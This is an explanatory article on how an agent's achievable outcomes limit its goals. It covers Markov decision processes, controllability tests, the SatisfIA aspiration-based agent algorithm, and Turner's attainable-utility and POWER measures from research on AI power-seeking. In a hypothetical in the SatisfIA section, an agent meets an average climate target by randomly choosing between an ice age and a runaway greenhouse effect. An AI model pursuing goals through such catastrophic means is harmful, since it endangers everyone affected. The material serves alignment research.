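# How an Agent's Achievable Influence Limits the Goals It Can Fulfil

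## Goals, policies and what an agent can bring about

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a company, a robot or a chess program. Its *environment* is everything else that affects what happens next. The range of outcomes an agent can bring about limits the goals it can fulfil. A shopper with an hour to spare, for example, cannot visit every market in the country. The theory of this limit draws on operations research, control engineering, information theory and the philosophy of action. It starts from a simple procedure of listing every way the agent could behave, working out what each would lead to, and checking whether any of them makes the goal likely enough.

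### A shopping trip as a decision process

A household robot's job is to fetch apples. In the morning it can walk to the market, take public transport, or stay home. Walking always gets it there. Public transport gets it there with probability 2/3 and otherwise returns it home without apples, after the market has closed. At the market it buys either three or six apples, and the day ends.

Such a story is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP has *states*, which are the situations the agent can be in. Here, the agent can be at home in the morning, at the market, or at the end of the day with no apples, three or six. An MDP also has *actions*, which are what the agent can do in each state, and *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities can depend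 only on the current state and action, so the modeller has to include any history that matters in the state. Most versions also include a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, but we can leave it out for now because it doesn't affect what the agent can bring about.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. "Walk, and at the market buy six" is a policy. A policy can make the next action depend on what has happened so far, or on a coin toss. It can also use memory. For example, a robot that buys six apples if it came by bus and three if it came on foot has to remember how it travelled, because the market is the same state either way.

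The *horizon* is the number of steps over which outcomes count. In *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018), it is the number of steps within which the agent must reach its target. The horizon alone can determine whether the agent can do so. The robot needs one step to travel and one to buy an apple, so no policy can get it an apple within a horizon of one step.

### The achievable range

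With three choices at home and two at the market, the robot has six deterministic policies. The two that begin with staying home produce the same distribution over the day's apples, so there are five different distributions in total.

| At home | At the market | No apples | Three apples | Six apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | (never gets there) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk | Buy three | 0 | 1 | 0 |
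| Walk | Buy six | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transport | Buy three | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Transport | Buy six | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The *achievable range* is the set of all probability distributions over outcomes that at least one policy would produce. It contains the distributions in the five rows and every mixture of them, because a policy can choose at random. For example, a robot that walks and then tosses a fair coin to decide between three apples and six gets each with probability 1/2. By mixing the first three rows in the right proportions, the robot can produce any distribution over none, three and six apples, so the transport rows do not enlarge the range.

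Suppose that roadworks close the footpath. This removes the two walking rows. Every remaining policy leaves at least a 1/3 chance of no apples, so the achievable range shrinks to the distributions with that property. The goal "bring home some apples, with 90% reliability" was easy the day before but is now impossible, even though the robot is just as clever and the market is still open.

This is the basic limit in miniature. A goal picks out a set of acceptable outcomes, G. Whichever policy π the agent follows,

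P(G | π) ≤ max P(G | π′),

where the maximum runs over every policy π′ open to the agent. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) defines this maximum for the goal of ever reaching a given set of states. The inequality is close to a tautology, and all its force comes from the word "every". Thinking harder can bring an agent up to the limit but cannot take it past. To raise the limit, something has to change in the environment, in the actions on offer, in what the agent can observe or in the horizon.

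Because everything in the problem is linear, a standard technique called linear programming can find the maximum without trying every mixture of policies. Let w, b and c be the probabilities that the robot walks, takes transport and stays in; they add up to 1. The robot reaches the market with probability w + 2b/3, and its chances of buying three apples and of buying six must add up to that figure. The largest chance of six that these constraints allow is 1, or 2/3 if the footpath is closed and w must be zero. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the general version, in which the unknowns are the probabilities that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. Each assignment of those probabilities that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a policy, and each policy to such an assignment. These assignments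 form a solid with flat faces, and *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) notes that its corners are policies without coin tosses. A linear quantity always reaches its maximum at some corner, so the agent never needs to toss a coin when it has a single goal.

With two goals it may. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with three actions and two targets. One action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never the second; another reaches the second with probability 0.8 and never the first; the last reaches each of them with probability 0.5. The best chance for the first target is 0.6 and the best for the second is 0.8, yet no policy offers both figures together. An agent that wants the first target with probability 0.55 and as much of the second as it can then get has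 to toss a coin between the first action and the last, which leaves it 0.25 for the second. So a list of the agent's best prospects goal by goal, its *attainable utility* for each, holds less than the achievable range does. (Their word "achievable" is slightly looser than the one here: it covers any pair of probabilities that some policy matches or exceeds.)

### Influence, control and attainment

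A coin lies hidden under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails. An agent can turn it over or leave it alone. Whichever face ends up on top, the other would have been there if the agent had acted differently, so the agent has *influence*, meaning that the outcome depends on what it does, in this case completely. But no policy produces heads more than half the time, so the agent has no *control*, which is the ability to choose which of several outcomes comes about.

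*Attainment* is the probability that the agent's pursuit of a particular goal succeeds. It can be high even when the agent has no influence, as when the goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow. It can also fall short of the limit. With the footpath open, a robot could be certain of getting its six apples, but if it takes the bus out of habit, it gets them with probability 2/3.

Some writers combine these notions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This excludes the sunrise, which happens without anyone's action, and winning a lottery without cheating, which nobody can do reliably. Whoever sets the goal decides how much reliability is enough, which seems right, since a 95% success rate may be fine for office equipment but is far too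 low for a parachute. But because this definition of control already includes success, it obscures the case of the coin under the cup, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and the agent still cannot get what it wants.

Such cases are common in chaotic systems, where small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes an idealised table on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from its neighbours. Two balls that start on almost the same path strike a disk at slightly different points and leave at slightly different angles, so the gap between them grows at least fivefold per bounce. If the balls start an atom's width apart (10⁻¹⁰ metres), then after 12 bounces the gap has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², to at least 2.4 centimetres.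 That is more than a disk's radius, so one ball may hit the next disk squarely while the other misses it. Whoever launches the ball therefore has enormous influence over where it is after 12 bounces but cannot use that influence, because nobody can aim more finely than an atom's width.

Heninger adds that professional players still do well, by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable. He concludes that without prediction, an agent cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. This goes further than the calculation, which covers a ball that nobody touches between bounces. An agent that can look again and correct its course only has to predict as far as its next correction.

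Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried this on a simulated storm. Their controller had only noisy measurements and one-hour forecasts. Once an hour, for 72 hours, it chose places at which to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air, typically about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, but not in the one that confined the removals to the fewest places. Although the removals covered a small area, they were equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface there by roughly a quarter to a half, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from exploiting chaos and how much from the strength of the interventions. This was also one idealised storm, and Sawada and colleagues say they did not set out to show that real cyclones are controllable.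 Still, the experiment shows that a chaotic system is not necessarily beyond control, which depends on how often the agent can observe and act compared with how fast errors grow.

### Expected value, entropy and mutual information

Coins also serve to introduce three quantities that recur throughout the subject. Suppose a toss of a fair coin wins six apples on heads and nothing on tails. The *expected value* is each payoff times its probability, added up: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 0 = 3 apples. It is the average over many tosses, and no single toss ever yields it. Goals about averages and goals about particular outcomes can therefore come apart. The shopping robot can secure five apples on average, by walking every day and buying six on two days out of three and three on the other. It can never come home with exactly five. (The span from the lowest to the highest expected total, here from 0 to 6 apples,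 is the robot's *feasibility interval*.)

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. For example, an agent lays a coin on a table, choosing heads up or tails up with equal probability. An observer who doesn't know the agent's action has 1 bit of uncertainty about which face is up. Learning the action removes all of it, so the mutual information between action and face is 1 bit. If the agent's hand slips one time in ten and the coin lands the other way up, learning the action leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information drops to 0.53 bits.

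For the coin under the cup, the mutual information between action and outcome is zero, because learning that the agent turned the coin over leaves heads and tails exactly as likely as before. So mutual information can be zero even when the agent has total influence over the outcome, if the effect of its action depends on something hidden. If the agent can lift the cup first, it can get heads every time by turning the coin only when it sees tails. Looking at the coin doubles its best chance of getting heads without changing its physical powers.

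### Why the limit is hard to know

The shopping world is small enough to solve on paper, and all its probabilities are given. Neither is true for real agents, and their estimates of what they can achieve may go wrong in three places.

An agent computes its achievable range using a *world model*, its representation of how actions and other events change the state of things. If the footpath is closed and the bus actually gets through only half the time, the robot's best chance of getting six apples is 1/2, even if its model implies otherwise. An agent that does not know the probabilities can estimate them by trying actions and counting the outcomes. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, though, that sampling can at best give an answer that is probably close to the truth, and a small chance of serious error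 always remains.

A policy that fulfils a goal may exist without the agent being able to find it. A world with m separate two-way choices has 2ᵐ deterministic policies, and *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* describes a case in which every one of them yields a different expected total. Some methods avoid checking each policy, but they too struggle with large problems. According to Brázdil and colleagues, linear programming often falls behind other methods above a few thousand states, and the usual alternative, which improves its estimates in rounds, cannot handle more than a few million. They add that until about a decade before they wrote, popular verification programs ran this iterative method in a way that produced only lower bounds on the best chance of success, with no sound rule for when to stop. Many sampling methods still give only lower bounds. A high enough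 lower bound shows that a goal is within reach, but a low one does not show that it is out of reach. An agent that has found a policy with a 40% chance of success knows that the best possible chance is at least 40%, but not whether 90% is possible. Ruling out 90% requires an upper bound, which is a proof that no policy does better than some lower figure, and a failed search does not provide one.

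An agent can choose a plan and still fail to carry it out. Brázdil and colleagues mention a robot that selects "move east" but ends up to the north because its navigation fails. If the designers know how often that happens, they can include it in the transition probabilities, and the limit on what the robot can achieve will already account for it. Lapses that the model leaves out are harder to handle. A Markov decision process assumes that the agent is free to take any available action at each step. Suppose a shopper sets out meaning to buy six apples but always settles for three at the till. The model still contains a policy that brings home six with certainty, but philosophers disagree about whether that plan was ever among the shopper's options.

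## Computing the range of outcomes before accepting a goal

An agent that works out the range of outcomes it can achieve can turn down a goal outside that range before starting work on it. Engineers have made such checks since about 1960 in control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems. The basic check ignores chance and tests only whether the agent can bring the system into a given state at all.

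### Reachable states

A cart runs on a straight track without friction. Two numbers make up its state, its position x and its speed v. At each step the agent gives it a push u, after which

x′ = x + v and v′ = v + u,

where the dash marks the value one step later. A push therefore changes the speed at once but the position only a step after that.

Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0 and the agent pushes it twice, first by u₀ and then by u₁. The cart is then at position u₀ with speed u₀ + u₁. So to bring it to any position x at any speed v, the agent pushes by x and then by v − x. To stop it at position 10, for instance, the agent pushes by 10 and then by −10. If the agent can push as hard as it likes, it can bring the cart to any state within two steps.

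*Kalman's rank test*, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, gives the same answer without solving for the pushes. It applies to any linear system, one whose next state is z′ = Az + Bu, where z is the list of numbers that describe the state, u is the agent's input, and A and B are matrices of fixed coefficients. An input adds Bu to the next state, ABu to the one after that, then A²Bu, and so on. For the cart, a unit push has added (0, 1) to position and speed after one step and (1, 1) after two. These point in different directions, so the agent can combine them to produce any position together with any speed. For a state of n numbers, the test puts B, AB and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix and finds its *rank*, the number of independent directions among its columns. The agent can reach every state if and only if the rank is n. Further columns never add an independent direction,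 so the agent can reach any reachable state within n steps.

Lall's Stanford lecture *Controllability and state transfer* gives an example that fails the rank test. A spring joins two equal masses, and the agent controls only the tension between them. Four numbers describe the state (two positions and two speeds), but the controllability matrix has rank two. The agent can only move the masses in mirror image, because a force between two bodies cannot shift their common centre of mass.

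Real motors have limits, so suppose that each push on the cart must lie between −1 and 1. The quickest way forward is to push at full strength every time, which brings the cart to positions 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 after one, two, three, four and five steps. With a horizon of four steps, the cart can therefore reach position 3 but not position 10. A cart that reaches position 10 in five steps also has a speed of at least 3 when it arrives, so it keeps moving. Stopping at position 10 takes seven steps, and stopping at position 3 takes four. The rank test does not account for these limits because it assumes unlimited pushes.

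### Effort and practical reach

One way to measure effort is to square each push and add up the squares. Stopping the cart at position 10 in two steps takes an effort of 10² + 10² = 200. Over five steps, the pushes that take the least effort are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, for a total of 10. Over ten steps, the minimum falls to about 1.2. A cap on each push is a separate constraint from a cap on total effort, since even the five-step plan with the least effort includes pushes of 2, which a cap on each push might not allow.

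The *controllability Gramian* yields such figures for every state at once. For t steps it is the matrix

W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + … + Aᵗ⁻¹BBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵗ⁻¹,

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The least effort that takes the system from rest to state z is zᵀW⁻¹z, where W⁻¹ is the inverse of W. The states within reach of one unit of effort form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. Stanford University's *Controllability and Observability* (2001) calls its long directions strongly controllable and its short ones weakly controllable. After five steps, the cart's ellipse extends 5.8 units from its centre in the longest direction, where the cart is ahead of its start and still moving forward. It extends only 1.2 units in the shortest, where the cart is ahead of its start but already moving back.

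Allowing more time never increases the effort needed to reach a state, and may reduce it. But if a system settles back to rest after every push, the effort never falls below some positive minimum. In an unstable system, a small push can be enough, because the instability carries the state the rest of the way. *Controllability and state transfer* (Stanford University, 2003), an earlier version of Lall's lecture, describes this as the basis of highly manoeuvrable, unstable aircraft.

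A system can pass the rank test even if its ellipsoid is extremely thin in some direction. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, give the example of a one-way chain, in which each node drives the next and the agent pushes only the first. The chain passes the test at any length, because the columns of its rank-test matrix are perfectly independent. But suppose every node starts at 0, and the agent has one unit of time to bring the last node to 1 with all the others back at 0. The least effort required, calculated from the Gramian, is 1 for a single node, 12 for two nodes, 720 for three and 100,800 for four.

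Sun and Motter then simulated random networks. Each node held a number that changed under the influence of its neighbours, and the controller could push only some of the nodes. The rank test implied that pushing one node was enough to control any of these networks. Sun and Motter computed the least-effort inputs and counted a run as a success if the computed end state came within a millionth of the target. The method always failed with few pushed nodes and nearly always worked with many, and the change came abruptly when the controller pushed about a fifth of the nodes. Choosing the best-connected nodes, the worst-connected or a random selection made almost no difference.

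The paths were also long. In networks of 100 nodes of which the controller pushed 15, the average path to a target 0.01 away was about 100,000 long. The cart example shows why detours happen. Suppose the cart is rolling forward at speed 1 and the agent wants it slightly further back, at the same speed. The agent can move the cart only by changing its speed, so it has to brake, reverse, and then speed up forward again. Sun and Motter prove that nearly every state of a linear system has nearby targets that require such a detour, unless the agent pushes every component directly.

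Higher numerical precision helps little, because the precision required grows exponentially as the number of pushed nodes falls. Sun and Motter compare this to the limit on long-term prediction in chaotic systems, which also limits the pinball player. *Networkcontrology* (2015) concludes that, in practice, a system should count as controllable only if its Gramian still has full rank after treating values too small for the available precision as zero.

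This limit is partly physical and partly a result of the method of calculation. Sun and Motter's failures came from rounding errors in inverting the Gramian. *Global network control from local information* (2025) presents a method that avoids the inversion and still applies when the Gramian is nearly singular, although it performs better when the Gramian is better balanced. The effort of 100,800 required for the chain is not due to rounding, and an agent with a perfect computer would still have to supply it.

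### Feasibility intervals

The pushes fully determine where the cart goes, but where chance plays a part, an agent often cannot guarantee any single outcome. It can still work out which average outcomes it could produce. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research helped to start, designs AI agents around this calculation. Its agents receive a target, or *aspiration*, such as a certain number of apples on average, rather than maximising anything. Before each action, they work out what is still possible.

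Let some quantity, such as the household's stock of apples, change by δ at each step, and call the sum of these changes the *total*. Write H(s) for the highest expected total that the agent can still collect from state s onward, and H(s, a) for the highest if it first takes action a. Then

H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [δ + H(s′)], and H(s) = the largest H(s, a) over all actions a,

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and H is 0 once the episode has ended. The lowest expected totals, L(s, a) and L(s), obey the same equations with "smallest" in place of "largest". These are *Bellman equations*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and the agent solves them backward from the end. The feasibility interval of a state runs from L(s) to H(s), and that of an action from L(s, a) to H(s, a).

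In the shopping world, the market and walking both have the interval [3, 6]. Transport has a 2/3 chance of getting through, so its interval is two thirds of that, or [2, 4]. Staying in gives [0, 0]. The interval for home runs from the lowest of these figures to the highest, so it is [0, 6].

If the model is correct, the agent can produce an expected total E from state s if and only if E lies between L(s) and H(s). One half of this is true by definition, since no policy beats the highest value or undercuts the lowest. For the other half, let

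p = (E − L(s)) / (H(s) − L(s)),

and let the agent toss a weighted coin once, at the start. With probability p it follows the policy that maximises the total, and otherwise it follows the policy that minimises it. The average then comes out at exactly E. For a target of 2.5 apples, p is 5/12, so the robot fetches six apples with probability 5/12 and otherwise stays in. (If the two ends of the interval coincide, every policy gives the same average and the agent needs no coin.)

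The interval also covers goals about probabilities. If every acceptable final state adds 1 to the total and everything else adds 0, the expected total is the probability of success. The upper end of the interval is then the highest probability of success any policy can achieve. If the states scored 1 are unwanted instead, the lower end is the smallest probability to which the agent could reduce them.

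### Steering toward a target average

Swinging between the two extremes is a poor way to hit an average. SatisfIA's basic algorithm gives the agent gentler ways of doing it, and the agent goes through the same steps in every state:

1. For each available action, find the value in the action's feasibility interval that lies closest to the current target. This is the action's own target.
2. Pick one action whose own target is at or below the current target, and one whose own target is at or above it. (They may be the same action.)
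3. Work out the probabilities with which to choose between the two so that their own targets average out to the current target.
4. Choose at random with those probabilities, take the action, and observe the new state.
5. Note how far up the action's interval its own target lay, say a quarter of the way. The new target lies the same fraction of the way up the new state's interval.

Suppose that the robot has a target of 2.5 apples.

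| Action | Feasibility interval | Action's own target |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in | [0, 0] | 0 |
| Walk | [3, 6] | 3 |
| Transport | [2, 4] | 2.5 |

If the agent randomises between staying in and walking, it has to walk with probability 5/6, because 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If it walks, it arrives at the market with a target of 3 and buys three apples.

It could also pick transport for both roles, since transport's own target is exactly the required 2.5 apples, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75 apples, so it buys six with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. If transport fails, the new target is 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

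The proof that this always works starts at the end of the episode and works backward. Once the episode is over, the only possible target is 0, and the agent meets it. Suppose that the agent meets its target on average from every later state. After an action, the target in each possible next state is the same fraction of the way up that state's interval as the action's target is between L(s, a) and H(s, a). Adding the immediate changes δ and averaging over the possible next states turns the lower ends of these intervals into L(s, a) and the upper ends into H(s, a). If each next target is a quarter of the way up its interval, for example, the same calculation gives the point a quarter of the way from L(s, a) to H(s, a), which is the action's target. The random choice in step 4 then makes the average over the two actions equal to the current target. The target also never leaves the feasibility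 interval, so step 2 always finds a suitable pair.

If bad luck leaves the agent with no influence over the outcome, the agent cannot compensate at that point. After transport fails, the robot's target is 0, even though the household still wants apples. The higher target of 3.75 on lucky days already makes up for the unlucky ones.

### Several quantities at once

Most errands involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. As with the two targets in Etessami and colleagues' example, separate figures for each quantity do not determine whether such a goal is feasible. Suppose apples cost the robot a euro each and transport costs two euros whether or not it gets through. Apples and spending both have the interval [0,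 6], which would seem to allow six apples for zero euros.

Dima and colleagues therefore work with the *feasibility set*, which contains every combination of expected totals that some policy produces. Each of the robot's deterministic policies gives one point, written here as (apples, euros): (0, 0) for staying in, (3, 3) and (6, 6) for walking, and (2, 4) and (4, 6) for transport. By tossing coins, the robot can also produce every point between these. The feasibility set is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (2, 4), (4, 6) and (6, 6). Feasibility sets are always convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. They also satisfy equations much like the Bellman equations above.

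In larger problems these sets can have very complicated shapes. Dima and colleagues replace them with *simplices*, the simplest solid shapes in any number of dimensions, such as a triangle for two quantities and a tetrahedron for three. With d quantities, a simplex has d + 1 corners. Each corner is the result of one reference policy, so the agent can achieve any point inside the simplex by mixing those policies.

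A feasible goal can fall outside the range computed from a given set of reference policies, so the choice of policies matters. Suppose the goal is to get three apples for at most four euros, on average. The triangle formed by staying in, walking for six apples and taking transport for three contains points that meet this goal. If the triangle is instead formed by staying in and the two transport policies, three apples cost at least 4.50 euros everywhere inside it, so the goal looks impossible, although walking achieves it for three euros. Suitable reference policies exist for every feasible goal, and Dima and colleagues give a procedure for finding them but don't prove how long it takes. In their simulations with d quantities, for d from one to eight, the procedure tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average.

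The target is now a region in which the expected totals should fall. At each step the agent may choose one action freely. Because this action may move the expected totals off target, the agent also picks one action for each corner of the simplex, to pull them toward that corner. For each action, it shifts the target region toward what that action can achieve and shrinks it until it fits. It then finds probabilities that keep the average inside the original region while giving the free choice as much weight as possible. With a single quantity, the agent mixes a freely chosen action with another that counteracts it.

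The computation is modest for a problem with so many policies. Once the reference policies are available, the work per step grows in proportion to the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. Preparation takes longer, in proportion to the number of possible transitions. This makes it practical to check a goal in a fairly large model before accepting it, provided the model can be written down.

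### What the guarantee is worth

Everything above assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, and the algorithm cannot detect errors in them. The SatisfIA researchers make the working assumption that the agent has a good enough world model, though they grant that no real agent will have a perfect one. They also describe their project as exploratory, without clear conclusions so far.

The proofs require a finite model without cycles, in which the agent never returns to a state it has left. Modellers can arrange this by making the time part of the state, so that being at home at nine and at home at ten count as different states. This adds many more states and requires the episode to end at a fixed time. The agent must also be able to see which state it is in, unlike the agent in the example of the coin under the cup.

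A more serious weakness is that a guarantee about an average does not restrict how the agent produces it. Suppose someone asks an agent to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. The coin-tossing policy in the proof of the feasibility result could achieve this on average by choosing at random, with calculated probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's researchers give this case as a reason not to use that policy.

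Aiming for an average makes sense when a task repeats. A household that eats 21 apples a week and wants a reserve of five can set each week's target at 26 minus its current stock, and over many weeks the surpluses and shortfalls largely cancel out. Errors in managing the climate cannot be relied on to cancel out this way, because there is no similar series of attempts.

The step-by-step algorithm allows less extreme behaviour but does not guarantee it. If the current target lies outside the chosen action's interval, the action's target is one end of that interval, and from then on the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser. Even in the shopping world, policies with the same average of 2.5 apples differ a good deal. In the table below, the variance is the average squared distance from 2.5.

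| Policy | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss between the extremes | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 8.75 |
| Walk for three, or stay in | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.25 |

Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent can keep the variance down by preferring actions whose own targets are close to the current one. Here that rule selects transport, whose target matches the current one exactly, but choosing transport more than triples the variance compared with walking or staying in. The rule uses only averages, so it doesn't account for the risk in the transport itself. Dima and colleagues also describe a more thorough method, which computes the variance of the final total by another backward recursion, but it requires the agent to know how it will choose at every later step.

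Rules meant to keep each action moderate also have problems. Suppose an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. One rule keeps the target near the middle of the feasibility interval, so the agent harvests six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third and none after that. Another rule keeps each day's harvest as small as possible while the target remains feasible, so the agent does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth, and has to take six on each of the last two. SatisfIA's researchers tried both rules and concluded that the problem was looking only one step ahead.

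A better remedy, at least for dangers that someone can name in advance, is to limit their probability in the goal. In the method for several quantities, one of the quantities can be the probability of an event, so the goal can set a minimum probability for a desired event and a maximum for an unwanted one. If the household wants 2.5 apples on average and at most a 1/4 chance of none, only the middle policy in the table qualifies. The household could lower that limit to 1/6 but no further, because every policy that averages 2.5 apples has at least a 1/6 chance of coming home with none. The temperature goal would need similar limits on the probability of an ice age, a runaway greenhouse effect, and every other disaster that the agent might otherwise use to balance the average.

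## Attainable utility: ability measured goal by goal

Limits on the probability of a disaster protect only against disasters that someone has thought to name. Alex Turner, who worked on this problem as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed a way to describe what is at stake without listing disasters. In his view, an event matters to an agent when it changes how well the agent can achieve its goals. When roadworks close the footpath, the shopping robot's best chance of bringing home six apples drops from 1 to 2/3, so the roadworks matter to a robot with that goal but not to one whose goal is to spend the day at home.

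### A value for every goal

To measure such changes, we can write a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number of points to each step the agent spends in each state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less. The attainable utility of the goal in state s is then

V(s) = max E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …],

where s₀ is the state s, the later terms follow the states the agent passes through, E is the expected value, and the maximum runs over every policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, this quantity has the name *optimal value function*. A feasibility interval contains two such values, without the discounting. Its upper end is the attainable utility of collecting as much of some quantity as possible, and its lower end is minus the attainable utility of collecting as little as possible.

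Turner calls an agent's attainable utilities across all goals its *attainable utility landscape*. Settlers choosing a site consider this landscape when they ask how easily they could get drinking water, grow crops or find goods to trade. Rich ore in the hills adds nothing to their landscape if they lack the tools to reach it. An event can change the landscape differently for different agents. If the sea floods a forest, the attainable utility of survival falls for the deer and rises for the fish.

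Turner computes attainable utility from the agent's own beliefs. The robot's real chance of getting six apples changed when the workmen closed the path, but its attainable utility changes only when the robot finds out. An agent with a poor world model can therefore have attainable utilities that differ greatly from what it could actually achieve.

A reader commenting on Turner's post *Attainable Utility Theory* struggled to see how its central claim could be anything but a tautology. Turner agreed that it was one, but said it was useful for correcting earlier work on the side effects of AI, which had focused on how much an agent disturbs the objects around it and had mostly ignored whether people could still get what they wanted afterwards.

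Other readers looked for events that seem to matter without changing anyone's prospects. A passenger's address determines what a taxi driver does next, but a driver who likes all addresses equally is no better or worse off after hearing it. Another reader imagined the destruction of a distant planet that nobody could have influenced, where joy and suffering exactly balanced. Turner replied that both cases felt to him like learning a fact, without the sense of impact he was trying to describe. The exchange shows that attainable utility is a separate quantity from surprise and from how much an agent has to change its plans. It hardly settles what the word "impact" means, since the readers' feelings differed from Turner's.

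### Recovering the environment from the landscape

Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two one-way doors, one leading to a kitchen and the other to a study. It must go through one of them at its first step and can never leave the room it enters. Turner describes each future open to the robot by a list of discounted visits, which he calls a *possibility*. Being in a room t steps from now adds γᵗ to that room's entry in the list. With γ = 1/2, choosing the kitchen gives an entry of 1 for the hall and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 for the kitchen.

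| Starting room | Possibilities (hall, kitchen, study) |
|---|---|
| Hall | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) |
| Kitchen | (0, 2, 0) |
| Study | (0, 0, 2) |

The *possibility function* gives this set of lists for each starting state. The attainable utility of a goal is the highest total that any list gives when each entry is multiplied by the points for its room. If the kitchen is worth 3 points a step, the study 2 and the hall nothing, the attainable utility is 3 starting from the hall, 6 from the kitchen and 4 from the study. Entering the kitchen raises the attainable utility of the goal of being in the kitchen, but removes any chance of being in the study. Turner shows that such opportunity costs exist in an environment exactly when some state has more than one possibility.

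In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner proves that in finite environments without chance, the landscape and the structure of the environment determine each other. Anyone who knows the environment can compute the landscape. One goal per state is enough to recover the environment's structure from the landscape. The goal for state x gives one point for each step spent in x and nothing elsewhere. From a state d steps away, the agent does best to go straight to x, so the goal's attainable utility there is γᵈ times its value at x. The agent can therefore reach x in a single step from any other state if and only if the value there is γ times the value at x. The agent can stay in x if and only if the value at x is 1/(1 − γ), the maximum, which it reaches by earning a point at every step.

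For the kitchen, these values are 1 in the hall, 2 in the kitchen and 0 in the study. So the robot can move from the hall to the kitchen in one step, can stay in the kitchen, and cannot get there from the study. Repeating this for each room recovers the whole map, except for the actions' names and any duplicate actions.

This is consistent with Etessami and colleagues' example, in which the best chances for two targets, 0.6 and 0.8, did not show which pairs of chances were possible. The landscape also contains goals that combine the targets, and the values of those goals supply the missing information. An agent that earns one point for each target it reaches can expect 1 point by choosing the action that reaches each with probability 0.5. With only the other two actions, it could expect at most 0.8.

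When outcomes involve chance, adding an action can leave the landscape unchanged. Suppose the shopping robot's model has a single state for being at home without apples, whether the robot stayed in or the bus brought it back. Taking the bus then has the same effect as choosing at random, with the right odds, between walking and staying in. For every goal, walking or staying in is at least as good as taking the bus, so the landscape is the same whether or not the town has one. The full set of possibilities does include the bus, and Turner proves that this set, given for every discount factor, determines the environment's transitions even when they involve chance.

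### Averaging over goals

A landscape contains infinitely many numbers, so comparing two of them requires a summary. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average attainable utility over a probability distribution of goals. Their measure is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where the expected value now runs over the goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the points for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

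Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of k end states, where it stays forever, and that the points for each state are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent goes to the state with the most points, so its POWER is the expected value of the largest of k random numbers. The probability that all k numbers are below x is xᵏ, so the expected maximum is k/(k + 1).

| End states within reach | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
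|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.917 |

A second option adds 1/6, a third adds 1/12, and an eleventh adds less than 0.01. The gains shrink because the agent needs only one good outcome, and each new option is less likely than the last to be the best.

An option adds less POWER if the agent cannot keep it. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can stay in one state but must leave a neighbouring state after one step. It can spend at most every other step in the second state, so for γ close to 1 its POWER is about 0.58, compared with 0.67 if it could stay in either. Reversible moves hardly change the POWER of a patient agent. Turner shows that if every state can be reached from every other, POWER becomes equal everywhere as γ approaches 1. A patient agent loses POWER only when it can no longer reach some long-run outcome.

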